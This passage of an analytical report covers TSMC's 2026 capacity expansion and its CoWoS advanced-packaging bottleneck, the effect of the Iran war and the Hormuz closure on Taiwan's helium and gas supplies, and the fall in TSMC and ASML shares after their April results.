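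Wei said that expansion was the fastest in the company's history, with nearly 20 factories under construction. 张's summary of the call gives nearly 25 projects, but the transcript in the same article and 郑 both give nearly 20, which also fits the 13 planned in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

The 2-nanometre node will probably bring the largest increase in advanced capacity in 2027. Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs said in July that TSMC had earlier shown plans to expand its 2-nanometre capacity by around 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Wei replied that the figure was now bigger, which fits his October forecast that this capacity would more than double in 2027. Customers who need 3-nanometre chips will have to rely mainly on converted machines and higher productivity until the first Tainan factory starts volume production in the first half of 2027. The factory may then need another year or two to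 reach full output.

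## Advanced packaging: how AI chips are joined and why supply was short

To make a working AI accelerator, manufacturers must cut the processors from a finished wafer, place memory beside them and wire the parts together so closely that they work almost as one chip. This is called advanced packaging, and in April 2026 TSMC was short of capacity for it as well as for wafers. On the April call, Wei told Laura Chen of Citigroup that packaging was "very tight also", according to LSEG's transcript.

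### Why one large chip is not enough

A lithography machine prints a chip by projecting a pattern from a mask, also called a reticle, onto the wafer. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, called the reticle limit. Engineers can join the patterns of neighbouring exposures if the wires are coarse, but this is much harder with billions of transistors. The limit therefore caps the size of a single chip, or "die". Nvidia's Blackwell processor gets around the limit by joining two dies, each close to the maximum size.

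Large dies also fail more often. If harmful defects fell at random on a wafer, with one per 10 square centimetres on average, about 42% of full-size dies would have none, compared with 65% of dies half that size. Designers can reduce the losses by switching off faulty sections of a die, but it is still often worthwhile to build a large processor from several smaller pieces.

The limit may tighten because high-NA lithography machines, the next generation, print finer patterns but expose only half the area at once. Wei acknowledged this drawback in July. In October, he said TSMC would start using the machines in 2030 and move towards a larger, 12-inch mask in 2031, according to 张. A larger mask could restore the lost area.

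Memory is the other reason for advanced packaging. An ordinary PC memory module has 64 data connections, while one stack of HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, has 2,048. A processor with eight such stacks needs more than 16,000 connections, far more than a normal circuit board can carry. Moving data a shorter distance also takes less energy.

### CoWoS step by step

TSMC's main method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The name gives the order of assembly. In its original form, it works like this:

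1. TSMC tests the processor wafers and cuts out the working dies. Memory companies supply finished, tested stacks.
2. On a separate silicon wafer, TSMC makes the connecting layer, or interposer. It has fine wires along its surface and copper-filled holes that carry power and signals down through the silicon.
3. Machines place the processors and memory stacks side by side on this wafer and join them to it with tiny solder bumps. A resin fills the gaps and holds the parts in place.
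4. TSMC grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper in the holes is exposed, adds larger bumps there and cuts the wafer into separate modules.
5. Each module goes onto a substrate, a small circuit board whose coarser wiring leads to the server. The package then gets a lid or other cooling surface and a final test.

The connecting layer has few or no transistors, and its wires are much wider than those in a 3-nanometre processor, so CoWoS doesn't need the scarce extreme-ultraviolet machines that limit wafer production.

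Assembly mistakes are expensive because a late fault can ruin processors and memory that worked before. If a package has ten parts and each placement succeeds 99% of the time, about one package in ten will have at least one fault.

### CoWoS variants and alternatives

| Method | How it connects the chips | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One continuous silicon layer | Very fine wiring throughout | Large silicon layers are expensive and hard to make |
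| CoWoS-R | Copper wiring in a plastic layer | Lower cost | Coarser wiring |
| CoWoS-L | A plastic layer with small silicon bridges between chips | Fine wiring where it matters, in larger packages | More complicated assembly |
| SoIC | Chips stacked on top of each other, with copper bonded directly to copper | Very short connections | Removing heat from the stack |
| CoPoS | Similar to CoWoS, but on a rectangular panel | More large packages per batch | New equipment, and keeping the panel flat |
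| EMIB (Intel) | Small silicon bridges inside the substrate | No large connecting layer | A more complicated substrate |

A single product can use both SoIC and CoWoS. In its MI300 accelerators, AMD stacks some dies with SoIC, then uses CoWoS to place the stack next to memory. TSMC also uses SoIC in COUPE, a platform for sending data between chips by light. On TSMC's July call, Wei said COUPE had just entered production and would become "fairly important" within a few years, because data centres need faster links that use less power.

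Intel's EMIB competes more directly with CoWoS. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which makes it easier to deliver power to the chips and memory above them. In April, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley said some customers were considering EMIB because its substrate-based method suited very large packages. Wei replied that TSMC already supplied the largest packages and was developing larger ones.

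In October, he said the largest package in volume production was five times the reticle limit, or about 4,300 square millimetres. He said he believed no other company could yet do this, and that the yield was very good. Zhang reports that TSMC is also developing packages of nine and 14 times the limit.

### Warpage, heat and panels

Packages bend when their temperature changes because the materials joined in them expand and shrink by different amounts, and larger packages bend more. If a package 100 millimetres wide cools by 100°C after soldering, silicon shrinks by about 0.03 millimetres and a typical substrate by about 0.15. For a given curvature, the height of the bow grows with the square of the width, so a 14-reticle package would bow 2.8 times as far as a five-reticle one of the same shape. The smallest solder joints are a few hundredths of a millimetre across, so even slight bending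 can break a connection.

Heat is a related problem. A current AI processor can use more than 1,000 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat. A package with more processors gives off more heat, right beside memory that works less reliably when hot. Stacking dies makes cooling even harder, because heat from the lower die has to pass through the upper one or escape downwards.

Laura Chen asked in April whether SoIC or CoPoS could solve the warpage problem. Wei agreed that warpage and heat were challenges and said TSMC had a lot of experience with them, but he didn't single out either method as the solution.

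CoPoS mainly addresses a different problem, which is that large rectangular packages fit poorly on round wafers. A square connecting layer of 14 reticles would measure about 110 millimetres on each side. Only three would fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, leaving about half of it unused. A panel of 510 by 515 millimetres, a common industry size, would hold 16 and leave about a quarter unused. The saving depends on the panel's size, since a 310-millimetre square panel would hold only four and waste as large a share of its area as the wafer.

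Wei said in April that TSMC was building a small line to test the CoPoS process and expected production "a couple of years later". In July, he said a line for a cheaper alternative to CoWoS, evidently the same one, needed about another year to mature. The two statements are compatible if the test line is ready in mid-2027 and larger volumes follow in 2028. CoPoS therefore could not relieve the 2026 shortage. In both months, Wei said CoWoS was still the main method.

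### Revenue and spending

TSMC does not publish how many CoWoS wafers it processes, so revenue is a better guide to how fast packaging is growing. The table converts packaging's shares of revenue, which TSMC gave in January, into dollars using the company's October forecast for 2026 revenue. The last column shows 10% to 20% of capital spending, the range TSMC gives for packaging, testing, mask making and "others" combined.

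| | Packaging's share of revenue | Packaging revenue (US$ billion) | Spending on packaging, testing, masks and others (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 8% | about 7 | |
| 2025 | slightly over 10% | just over 12 | 4.1–8.2 |
| 2026 | low teens (forecast) | about 19–23 | 6.0–12.8 |

TSMC's packaging revenue grew about 70% in 2025 and should grow 55% to 85% in 2026 if the January forecast of packaging's share of total revenue holds. The shortage developed even though packaging was growing much faster than the rest of the company. These figures include phone processors, which TSMC packages with a method called InFO, as well as AI chips.

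The 10% to 20% share of the January budget of US$52 billion to US$56 billion came to between US$5.2 billion and US$11.2 billion. Budget increases in April and July raised the low end of that range to about US$5.6 billion and then US$6.0 billion. All these figures are upper limits for packaging alone, and the ranges are too wide to show whether spending kept pace with demand.

In July, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked how much of the money went to packaging and suggested reporting it separately. Wei said TSMC shifted money to whichever machines were holding up production, sometimes in wafer making and sometimes in packaging. He added that some products now needed more testing, so testing machines had become scarce too. An increase in this part of the budget could therefore pay for testers without adding any CoWoS capacity.

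Estimates of CoWoS output in wafers per month can also be misleading, because packages are getting larger. A wafer holds about a dozen square connecting layers the size of five reticles, but only three the size of 14 reticles. If all customers moved from the smaller size to the larger, TSMC would need about four times as many wafers to make the same number of packages. Each package would contain more processors, so the number of packages isn't a reliable measure of computing power either.

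### New packaging factories

TSMC is expanding its packaging mainly in Taiwan. In 2024 it bought an existing factory in Tainan from the display maker Innolux and began building a packaging site in Chiayi. It has not said how many of its 13 planned factories in Taiwan are for packaging.

TSMC could use some of the space in Fab 2 and Fab 5, the two old wafer factories it plans to close, for advanced packaging. On the company's January call, Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked about local reports that it would convert some old factories to packaging. Wei confirmed that TSMC was reducing its 6-inch and 8-inch capacity to use its resources better, but did not mention packaging. The buildings would be more useful than the machines, since CoWoS uses 12-inch wafers.

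In January, TSMC was applying for permits for its first advanced packaging factory in Arizona, but it gave no opening date. Without packaging nearby, an AI processor made in Arizona may have to be shipped to Taiwan before it can go into a server.

### Outside assembly firms and Intel

TSMC also shares packaging work with outside companies known as OSATs ("outsourced semiconductor assembly and test"), the largest of which is ASE of Taiwan. Wei said in April that capacity was so tight that TSMC had to work with these partners while it also tried to expand its own capacity. The last steps of CoWoS are the easiest to share, because mounting modules on substrates is closer to what these firms already do. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that the partners were expanding in July.

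Sharing work with a rival foundry is more sensitive. In April, Chan asked whether TSMC would be comfortable letting a competitor such as Intel package TSMC-made processors. Wei answered indirectly. He called competitors' technology "very attractive" and said that more choice for customers could bring TSMC more business, but also that "we don't leave any business on the table".

Wei was much clearer in July, when Lai asked about EMIB-T. He said he welcomed the alternative and hoped it would succeed, because it would take some of the load off TSMC and help it sell more wafers. This makes commercial sense during a shortage, because customers have little reason to order wafers for processors that nobody can package. If Intel packages a processor, TSMC loses the packaging fee but keeps the larger wafer business.

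Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether competition from EMIB-T could, in the longer term, reduce the value TSMC gets from offering wafers and packaging together. Wei answered that the two businesses were different, and that if they weren't, ASE would have become a competitor in wafers as well.

ASE is a poor comparison because, unlike Intel, it has no advanced wafer factories. A customer that uses EMIB-T gets to know Intel's engineers and may find it easier to try Intel's wafers later. Wei is right that packaging skill alone doesn't give a company good transistors, but the arrangement gives Intel regular contact with TSMC's customers, which it could use to sell them wafers if its own manufacturing process is good enough.

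Customers also take a risk, because the layout of a die's connections depends on the package, so a designer can't simply switch to CoWoS if EMIB-T runs into trouble. When Lai asked in July what TSMC would do in that case, Wei said it would do whatever it could to help. When an analyst asked the same question in October, Wei said getting customers' products to market was TSMC's first priority, but again made no specific commitment. With its own packaging lines full, TSMC might have little capacity to offer.

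### Was packaging tighter than wafers?

An accelerator designer needs both wafers and packaging, so the scarcer of the two limits how many accelerators it can supply. If TSMC can make enough dies for 100 accelerators but package only 90, extra wafers won't increase the number of finished accelerators.

Evidence from early 2026 suggests that wafers limited supply more than packaging did. In January, the cloud provider that Wei quoted called TSMC's "silicon" the bottleneck, although that word could include packaging. In April, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan said customers still saw wafers as the biggest constraint.

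By July, packaging was clearly limiting supply separately from wafers. Wei said that it restricted his customers' growth, and later on the same call that "the gap is bigger". He didn't say whether he meant bigger than before or bigger than the gap in wafers, which he also described as very big. His welcome for EMIB-T is better evidence, because outside packaging can only increase TSMC's wafer sales if some customers would buy more wafers once they had somewhere to package them.

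TSMC's inventory is only weak evidence of whether packaging fell far behind. A large backlog would probably have caused unfinished products to pile up, and inventory did rise from 74 days' worth at the end of 2025 to 80 in March and 87 in June, before falling to 82 in September. That pattern would fit a packaging bottleneck that was worst around the middle of the year. But TSMC attributed the increase mainly to the start of 2-nanometre production, and dies waiting at an outside firm may not appear in its accounts at all.

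*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that 3nm and 2nm wafers and CoWoS packaging were still in short supply in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the capacity for both.

Whether packaging or wafers are scarcer also depends on the customer. Most phone processors don't need CoWoS, so their designers compete for wafers but not for CoWoS capacity. When a packaging shortage holds back AI accelerators, TSMC can use its 3-nanometre machines for phone chips and some server CPUs instead, so its wafer factories can be full even while packaging is the tighter limit for accelerators. The evidence does not establish that packaging was scarcer than wafers for TSMC as a whole.

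The packaging shortage will probably be easier to fix than the wafer shortage. Packaging requires less capital than wafer production, as Yu noted in July, and both Intel and the outside assembly firms can add capacity. Customers have far fewer alternatives for 3-nanometre wafers, and TSMC's new factories for them will not start volume production until 2027. If packaging catches up before then, wafer supply will again limit how many accelerators TSMC's customers can sell.

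## The Middle East war: supplies, energy and what the quarter could test

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, soon largely stopped. In 2025 Taiwan got most of its helium and a third of its liquefied natural gas (LNG) from Qatar, which ships both through the strait. TSMC kept producing, so it evidently got the supplies it needed, but its first-quarter revenue is much weaker evidence that the war did not hurt demand for AI chips.

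### The war and the strait

The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) dates the start of the war to 28 February, so the fighting overlapped with 32 of the first quarter's 90 days. On 2 March, the state company QatarEnergy suspended LNG production after attacks on its plants, according to S&P Global. By the next day, Taiwan's parliament was discussing reports that the Strait of Hormuz had closed (Taipei Times, 2026). Before the war, the strait carried roughly a fifth of the world's oil and LNG shipments, according to Reuters reporting in MarineLink's *Iran Outlines Terms for Restoring Hormuz Shipping* (2026).

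A ceasefire began on 8 April, eight days before TSMC published its results, but it did not stop the fighting altogether, according to The Business Times' *Why restoring normal traffic through Hormuz won’t be easy* (2026). In June, Iran and the United States signed an interim deal and more ships passed through the strait. Arab News' *The Strait of Hormuz’s future is unsettled even as more ships venture* (2026) reports that Iran soon declared it closed again, which the US disputed. Tanker traffic had plunged by 10 July, according to Nurmamat's *Tanker transit through Strait of Hormuz plunges as US-Iran ceasefire fractures* (2026). The disruption therefore lasted through most of the second quarter and all of the third.

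The war could leave TSMC short of materials or electricity, raise the prices it pays for them, or lead its customers to order fewer chips.

### Helium and other materials

Many chipmaking steps take place in a near vacuum, with almost no air to carry heat away. When a machine etches a pattern into a wafer, for example, helium flows through a thin gap behind the wafer and carries the heat to a cooled plate. Helium suits this job because it conducts heat well and doesn't react with other materials. The Deep Dive's *Qatar Shutdown Threatens A Third Of Global Helium Supply* also lists helium's uses in detecting leaks, where its tiny atoms help, and in carrying other gases during etching.

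Producers extract helium from natural gas, so Qatar's helium output stopped along with its LNG. Qatar produced 63 million cubic metres in 2025, about a third of the world total, according to US government figures in Mexico Business News' *War in Iran Cuts Global Helium Supply, Hits Chip Production*. Taiwan depended on Qatari helium far more than the average country did. In *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Simorre, a researcher at the French institute Ifri, uses Taiwanese customs data to put Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium imports at 86%. Taipei Times (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts it at only a third, but that figure is probably Qatar's share of world output.

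Helium is hard to stockpile. It leaks from its containers at about 1% a day, according to IDTechEx, so a full container loses about a quarter of its contents in a month. Around 200 of these specialised containers were stuck in the strait when the war began. The consultant Phil Kornbluth warned in Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* that moving and refilling them could take months. He said a severe shortage was coming but had not yet been felt.

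On the April call, Wendell Huang said TSMC bought special chemicals and gases, including helium and hydrogen, from several suppliers in different regions and held safety stocks. He therefore expected material supplies to have no near-term effect on operations, according to LSEG's transcript. He didn't say how long the stocks would last.

Having several helium suppliers helps only if they have separate sources, and two gas companies may both fill their containers in Qatar. TSMC is presumably one of Taiwan's largest helium users, so much of its supply probably came from Qatar too. But suppliers could redirect helium from elsewhere. Simorre reports that Air Liquide, one of TSMC's main suppliers, planned to do this and to draw on its underground storage in Europe.

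TSMC also recycles helium, a practice it expanded after earlier shortages, particularly in 2021. Simorre cites recovery rates as high as 80% to 90%. A factory that recovers 80% has to buy only a fifth of the helium it uses, so a small emergency delivery lasts much longer.

The rest of the world could not quickly replace a third of global helium output, so some buyers had to use less. TSMC was unlikely to be among them, because helium is a very small part of the cost of an advanced wafer and the company could afford to pay much more. Makers of cheaper chips have thinner margins and often no recycling equipment. Simorre found some were already facing longer delivery times and lower profits in April.

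In late March, TechInsights analyst Hutcheson (2026) predicted in *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect* that the helium problem would probably be a "nothing burger" for chip sales, because the industry's supply managers had always reacted quickly. His prediction held for TSMC at least through September.

Other materials were at risk too. Oil and gas refining produces sulphur, which is used to make the sulphuric acid that cleans wafers. Extreme-ultraviolet machines use hydrogen to keep their mirrors clean. Gas companies can produce hydrogen locally, but they usually make it from natural gas, so the price of hydrogen is likely to rise when natural gas becomes scarce.

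### Gas and electricity

Gas-fired power stations generated nearly 48% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, and Qatar supplied about 34% of Taiwan's LNG. Qatari gas therefore produced about 16% of the island's electricity, almost twice as much as TSMC uses. *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share at 9% and projects that it will reach 15% around 2030.

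Taiwan stores little gas. An energy official told Taipei Times (2026) in April that the island had about 11 days' worth onshore and would extend this to 14 days starting in 2027. CSIS puts the current reserve at 12 days.

These figures assume no more ships arrive. Taiwan lost about a third of its deliveries, so 11 days of gas could have covered the gap for about a month if all the other cargoes had arrived on time. The government used that time to buy replacements. By 9 March it had secured 20 of the 22 cargoes it needed for March and April, according to Focus Taiwan. AmCham Taiwan's *Energy Security Returns to the Forefront* (2026) adds that the government had arranged most of the May shipments.

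On 16 April, Huang cited the government's statement that it had secured enough LNG through at least May and was working on further supplies and backup power. TSMC therefore expected no near-term disruption. The assurance was modest because it relied on the government's statement and the end of May was only about six weeks away.

Taiwan could replace the gas, but importers could not all do so at once. Yukio Kani, head of the Japanese power company JERA, said in S&P Global's *LNG market lacks capacity to bridge supply gap from Hormuz disruptions* (2026) that the world had no spare capacity to fill the gap. Some cargoes meant for Japan and South Korea went to Taiwan instead. According to Simorre, Taiwan reportedly coordinated these changes with the two countries, which had an interest in keeping Taiwan's chip factories running.

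Taiwan also had a 40-day reserve of coal, which CSIS describes as a possible backup if gas ran short. In early April the government asked one coal-fired plant to produce more electricity. Cutting household gas use would have helped little, because households use only about 5% of Taiwan's LNG (Taipei Times, 2026). A severe shortage would therefore have affected power stations, and probably industry.

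### Who paid for the more expensive energy

Taiwan's government absorbed most of the increase in energy costs. CPC, the state company that imports all of Taiwan's LNG, expected to pay about US$6.5 billion extra for gas and oil by June or July. In April it raised gas prices by about 42% for power companies but only 5% for industrial users. Taipower, the state electricity company, estimated that the April increase would cost it about US$315 million a month. The government decided not to pass this on to electricity customers. Simorre links the decision to the local elections due in November and points out that taxpayers were in effect subsidising large industrial users.

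TSMC could easily have paid its share of the extra cost. If Taipower had divided that cost among its customers by electricity use, TSMC's 9% would have come to about US$85 million a quarter, or about 0.2% of its first-quarter revenue.

Materials could have added more to TSMC's costs than electricity. In April, Huang said the prices of certain chemicals and gases were likely to rise and might affect profitability, but that it was too early to say by how much. Helium prices had nearly doubled in some cases. TSMC's production costs, excluding depreciation, were about NT$220 billion in the first quarter. The war affected only some of these costs, but even if all of them, including wages, had risen by 10%, the gross margin would have fallen by just under 2 percentage points.

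Huang's prepared remarks in July no longer mentioned the Middle East or the prices of chemicals and gases, according to TSMC's transcript. TSMC may still have been paying more for materials, but the effect was evidently too small to list separately in the margin outlook. Gross margin was higher in both the second and third quarters than in the first.

The subsidies continued. In September, CPC kept gas prices unchanged for industry but raised them another 5.83% for power companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *Natural gas prices to consumers, industry to remain unchanged* (2026). Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget* reports that the government also proposed a NT$607.6 billion supplementary budget, with nearly 70% for energy subsidies and investment. TSMC's margins therefore don't show what the war would have cost it at market energy prices, although the estimate above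 suggests the difference was small.

### Why first-quarter revenue was a weak test of demand

A war can reduce demand for AI chips even if the factories keep running. Expensive energy raises the cost of running data centres, and a weaker economy makes it harder to raise money for new ones. In March, Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley said a disruption in the strait would not automatically stop chip production but could affect "the economics of building AI infrastructure". TSMC's record first quarter may not mean that AI demand was unaffected by these pressures.

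TSMC's first-quarter revenue is a poor test of whether the war hurt demand. It would have looked almost the same either way, for three reasons.

The fighting began two-thirds of the way through the quarter. Customers had ordered the chips months earlier, and most of the wafers TSMC shipped in March were probably in production before the first attack. TSMC held about 80 days' worth of inventory at the end of March, which gives a rough idea of how long production takes.

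TSMC also could not make enough advanced chips to meet demand. If the gap in March was similar to the 30% to 50% that analysts assumed in July, demand could have fallen by 23% to 33% before TSMC had any unsold capacity. Up to that point, falling demand would have shortened the queue without reducing revenue.

The monthly figures vary too much to show how the war affected TSMC. Year-over-year growth was 45.2% in March and 17.5% in April, so someone looking at only one of those months could conclude that the war had helped the company or seriously damaged it.

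TSMC's April forecasts were better evidence, because it had talked to customers after the war began. It expected revenue to rise by 10% in the second quarter and raised its growth forecast for the year. But the ceasefire had begun eight days earlier, so TSMC and its customers may have expected the disruption to end soon.

The spending plan was stronger evidence of confidence than optimistic talk, since TSMC would lose money if it built factories nobody needed. In April, however, the company only moved its plan towards the top of an existing range, at most US$2 billion above the midpoint, and most of the new capacity would open years later. The plan suggested that TSMC did not expect the war to change long-term demand, but it gave little indication of orders in the next few months.

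### The second and third quarters

The third quarter was a much better test than the first of the claim that AI demand could withstand the war. By then the war had lasted more than four months, and most of the chips TSMC shipped had probably entered production after it began. The table lists results that would have counted against that claim.

| Result that would have counted against the claim | What happened |
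|---|---|
| Revenue below TSMC's forecast | At the top of the range in the second quarter and above it in the third |
| A lower growth forecast for 2026 | Raised to slightly above 40% in July and about 44% in October |
| Less spending on new factories | Budget raised to US$60–64 billion in July and kept there in October |
| Lower revenue from high-performance computing | Up by 20% in the second quarter and 22% in the third |
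| Customers asking for less capacity | Requests still rising in October, according to Wei |

None of the unfavourable results occurred. Customers' requests are the most useful evidence because they would fall before revenue did. They are also the hardest for outsiders to check, since TSMC doesn't publish them. But the company supported its account by raising its spending plan by several billion dollars in July, just after the ceasefire broke down.

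This is good evidence that the war did not reduce AI demand enough to leave TSMC's advanced factories short of work. Demand might still have grown faster without the war, but the chip shortage makes that almost impossible to measure, because TSMC would have sold about the same number of chips either way.

Demand for phones and PCs is more likely to have suffered, because their buyers are more sensitive to prices. The war added to the economic uncertainty, but memory prices were also rising, so it is unclear how much of the 4% fall in smartphone revenue in the second quarter was due to the war.

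### The conflict in December 2026

The war has not ended, and the Strait of Hormuz remains dangerous. In early October, Iran said it would keep the strait closed until seven conditions were met, according to Offshore Engineer's *Iran Set to Keep Hormuz Shut Until Seven Demands Are Met* (2026). In an interview broadcast on 19 November, President Trump said the United States would "see what happens after January 1", The Delaware Dispatch reports. By 3 December, the US blockade of Iranian shipping had redirected 163 commercial vessels, and Iran claimed that another oil tanker had hit a mine in the strait (CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*).

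Gas supplies from Qatar have not returned to normal either. In June, CPC hoped to receive Qatari LNG from early September, but that depended on the strait reopening (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). On 23 November, South Korea was still asking Qatar for priority for LNG supplies once production and shipping recovered (The Korea Herald, 2026, *S. Korea asks Qatar to prioritize LNG supplies once production, shipping normalize*).

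A peace agreement would restore most, but not all, of the lost supply. The attacks destroyed about 17% of Qatar's LNG export capacity, and QatarEnergy expected repairs to take three to five years. They also cut Qatar's helium exports by about 14%, equal to roughly 5% of world production. Taiwan is trying to depend less on the Gulf by buying more American gas. It is also considering restarting two nuclear plants, but CSIS estimates that neither could restart before 2028.

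The longer the disruption lasts, the more it could affect TSMC indirectly. In April, people in the industry told Simorre that chips for cars and consumer electronics could become scarce if the disruption in the strait continued beyond the third or fourth quarter, because manufacturers would save helium for more profitable products. AI servers also need some inexpensive chips, such as those that manage power. A helium shortage at another chipmaker could therefore delay the data centres of TSMC's customers, even if TSMC had all the helium it needed.

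## Why TSMC and ASML shares fell after record results

TSMC's New York shares fell about 3.1% on 16 April 2026, the day it reported its highest ever quarterly profit, and its Taipei shares fell 2.64% the next day. Shares in ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines in TSMC's factories, had fallen on 15 April after it raised its sales forecast. Investors had already bid up both companies' shares because they expected good news. Those expectations explain the falls better than the war, rising costs or limits on sales to China, although nobody can prove what caused a 3% fall on a particular day.

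Only TSMC's results were a record. ASML's sales were 10% lower than in the previous quarter.

### Good results and surprising results

A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so new results move the price if they change those expectations. A good result that investors already expected gives them no new reason to buy, while a bad result can raise the price if they had feared worse.

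Investors already knew much of the good news TSMC reported in April, because its first-quarter revenue had been public since 10 April. TSMC (2026) had announced January revenue, about 35% of the quarter's total, on 10 February.

The profit beat LSEG's estimate by 5.4%, or about NT$29 billion. That is about NT$1.1 per share, and a share cost NT$2,085 just before the results. The extra profit therefore mattered mainly as a sign of what TSMC might earn in later years. If investors became slightly less confident about those later earnings, that could outweigh the extra profit. When the Taipei price fell by NT$55 on 17 April, TSMC's market value dropped by about NT$1.4 trillion, two and a half times its profit for the quarter.

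### What ASML makes and what it reported

ASML sells lithography machines, including the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) ones that no other company makes, and TSMC is its largest customer. Chipmakers order these machines well before they can sell the chips made with them, so ASML's forecasts are an early sign of how much chipmakers plan to expand. The two companies' interests differ on how much TSMC spends on machines, because that spending is revenue for ASML and a cost for TSMC.

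The table compares the figures that ASML (2026) published on 15 April with the analysts' estimates in TradeTheNews' *Reports Q1 Net €2.76B v €2.58Be, Rev €8.77B v €8.55Be* (2026).

| € billion | ASML | Analysts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First-quarter sales | 8.77 | 8.55 |
| First-quarter net profit | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Second-quarter sales forecast | 8.4–9.0 | 9.1 |
| 2026 sales forecast | 36–40 (previously 34–39) | |

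ASML raised the midpoint of its 2026 sales forecast by 4%, from €36.5 billion to €38 billion, but the midpoint of its second-quarter forecast was about 4% below what analysts expected. Together, the two forecasts imply sales of about €20.5 billion in the second half of the year, 18% more than in the first, so ASML was expecting sales to come later in a year for which it had raised its forecast. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said demand for chips was outpacing supply and customers were speeding up their expansion plans.

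ASML had stopped publishing the value of its new orders, which had reached €13.2 billion in the previous quarter, so investors had less evidence than usual to weigh against the weak quarterly forecast.

ASML's first-quarter results were also a poor guide to TSMC's. *Why ASML and TSMC’s Q1 2026 Results Didn’t Stir Markets* (Rao, 2026) reports that memory-chip machines rose from 30% to 51% of ASML's machine sales in one quarter, and South Korea's share rose from 22% to 45%. Those sales mostly reflect expansion by Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large Korean memory makers.

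### How far the shares moved

Press reports of the falls mix closing prices with intraday prices. TSMC's shares also react at different times in New York and Taipei. The company holds its calls after the Taipei market closes, so New York investors trade on the results first and Taipei follows the next day. The October call, for example, began at 2 p.m. in Taipei and 2 a.m. in New York (TSMC, 2026).

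| | Market | Move | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, 15 April | Amsterdam | Up 1.5%, then down about 4% | During the day |
| ASML, 15 April | New York | Down 3.3% to 4% | During the day |
| TSMC, 16 April | Taipei | Up 0.2% to NT$2,085 | Close, before the results |
| TSMC, 16 April | New York | Down 3.1% | Whole session |
| TSMC, 17 April | Taipei | Down 2.6% to NT$2,030 | Close |
| TSMC, 20 April | Taipei | Down 0.2% to NT$2,025 | Close |
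| TSMC, 23 April | Taipei | Up 1.5% to NT$2,080 | Close |

The ASML figures come from *ASML raised its sales forecast due to the AI boom* (Maliarenko, 2026) and *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News?* (Duprey), both written while the markets were open. Barchart confirms that ASML closed lower that day. *TSMC Drops 55 NTD, Taiwan Stocks Fall 327 Points* (Chiang, 2026) gives TSMC's Taipei close on 17 April. MEXC's *TSMC (TSM) Crushes Q1 Estimates* (2026) is the source for New York, but it puts the Taipei fall at 2.4%, which is less than the fall at the close.

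Both shares had risen before the fall. TSMC gained 2.79% in New York on 14 April and 1.22% in Taipei on 15 April, when it reached a record high, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares set new high, led by TSMC* (2026). Duprey says ASML had climbed steadily for two weeks. The fall on 17 April left TSMC's Taipei price only 1.2% below its close on 14 April, and the share recovered nearly all of the loss within four more sessions.

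### High expectations and modest forecasts

On 15 April, before the results came out, Kerry Huang of Concord Securities told Focus Taiwan that many investors expected "positive leads" from TSMC's conference the next day. Someone who buys shares in expectation of good news has little reason to hold them once it is out. Focus Taiwan's *Taiex's gains eroded as TSMC falls to negative territory* (2026) reports that dealers later gave this explanation, saying investors "sold on news".

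The financial analyst Tsai Ming-han also expected a fall, and his prediction was close to what happened. He said in *AI Demand Lifts TSMC to Record Quarterly Earnings* (Wu and LaMattina, 2026) that the price could easily drop and usually moved little for about a week after an earnings call.

The shares' earlier rise and the high expectations are well documented, but there is little evidence of why investors sold. "Profit-taking" is hard to disprove because it can be offered as an explanation for almost any fall from a record high, since the share will nearly always have risen beforehand.

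TSMC raised its 2026 growth forecast only slightly. Many investors had probably expected that much already, so the increase gave them little reason to pay more for the shares. The claim that it disappointed them is an inference.

ASML's forecast for the second quarter was below the €9.1 billion estimate that analysts had already published. Barchart attributes the fall in ASML's shares to that forecast. Duprey writes that, according to the bank UBS, the higher forecast for the year would raise analysts' profit estimates by only a few percent.

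Even this explanation does not fully fit the timing. ASML (2026) released its figures at 7 a.m., two hours before trading began in Amsterdam, and the shares first rose by 1.5%. Investors may have needed time to study the forecast, but something else may also have pushed the price down later in the day.

### Proposed limits on sales to China

On 2 April, a group of American lawmakers introduced the MATCH bill, which would further restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. ASML shares fell 4.7% in Amsterdam on 7 April, the first trading day there after Easter, as Oninvest (2026) reports. China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025.

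ASML's results then showed that China's share of its machine sales had fallen from 36% in the fourth quarter to 19% in the first. Caixin's *ASML’s China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026) attributes the decline to existing American export controls. Machine sales to China fell by about €1.5 billion, more than the €0.95 billion decline in ASML's total sales. Machine sales to the rest of the world rose by about 5%.

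The decline was large but not very surprising, since ASML had already forecast that China's share would drop to about 20% in 2026. The bill was also nearly two weeks old by 15 April. ASML said its new sales range allowed for different outcomes of the export control talks, but it raised the bottom by €2 billion and the top by only €1 billion, so if anything it seemed less worried about a bad year than before.

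The risk remained and may have made some investors quicker to sell, but it can't easily explain why TSMC fell too. Customers in China accounted for only 7% of TSMC's revenue, and most of its factories are in Taiwan.

### Costs, the war and opposition to data centres

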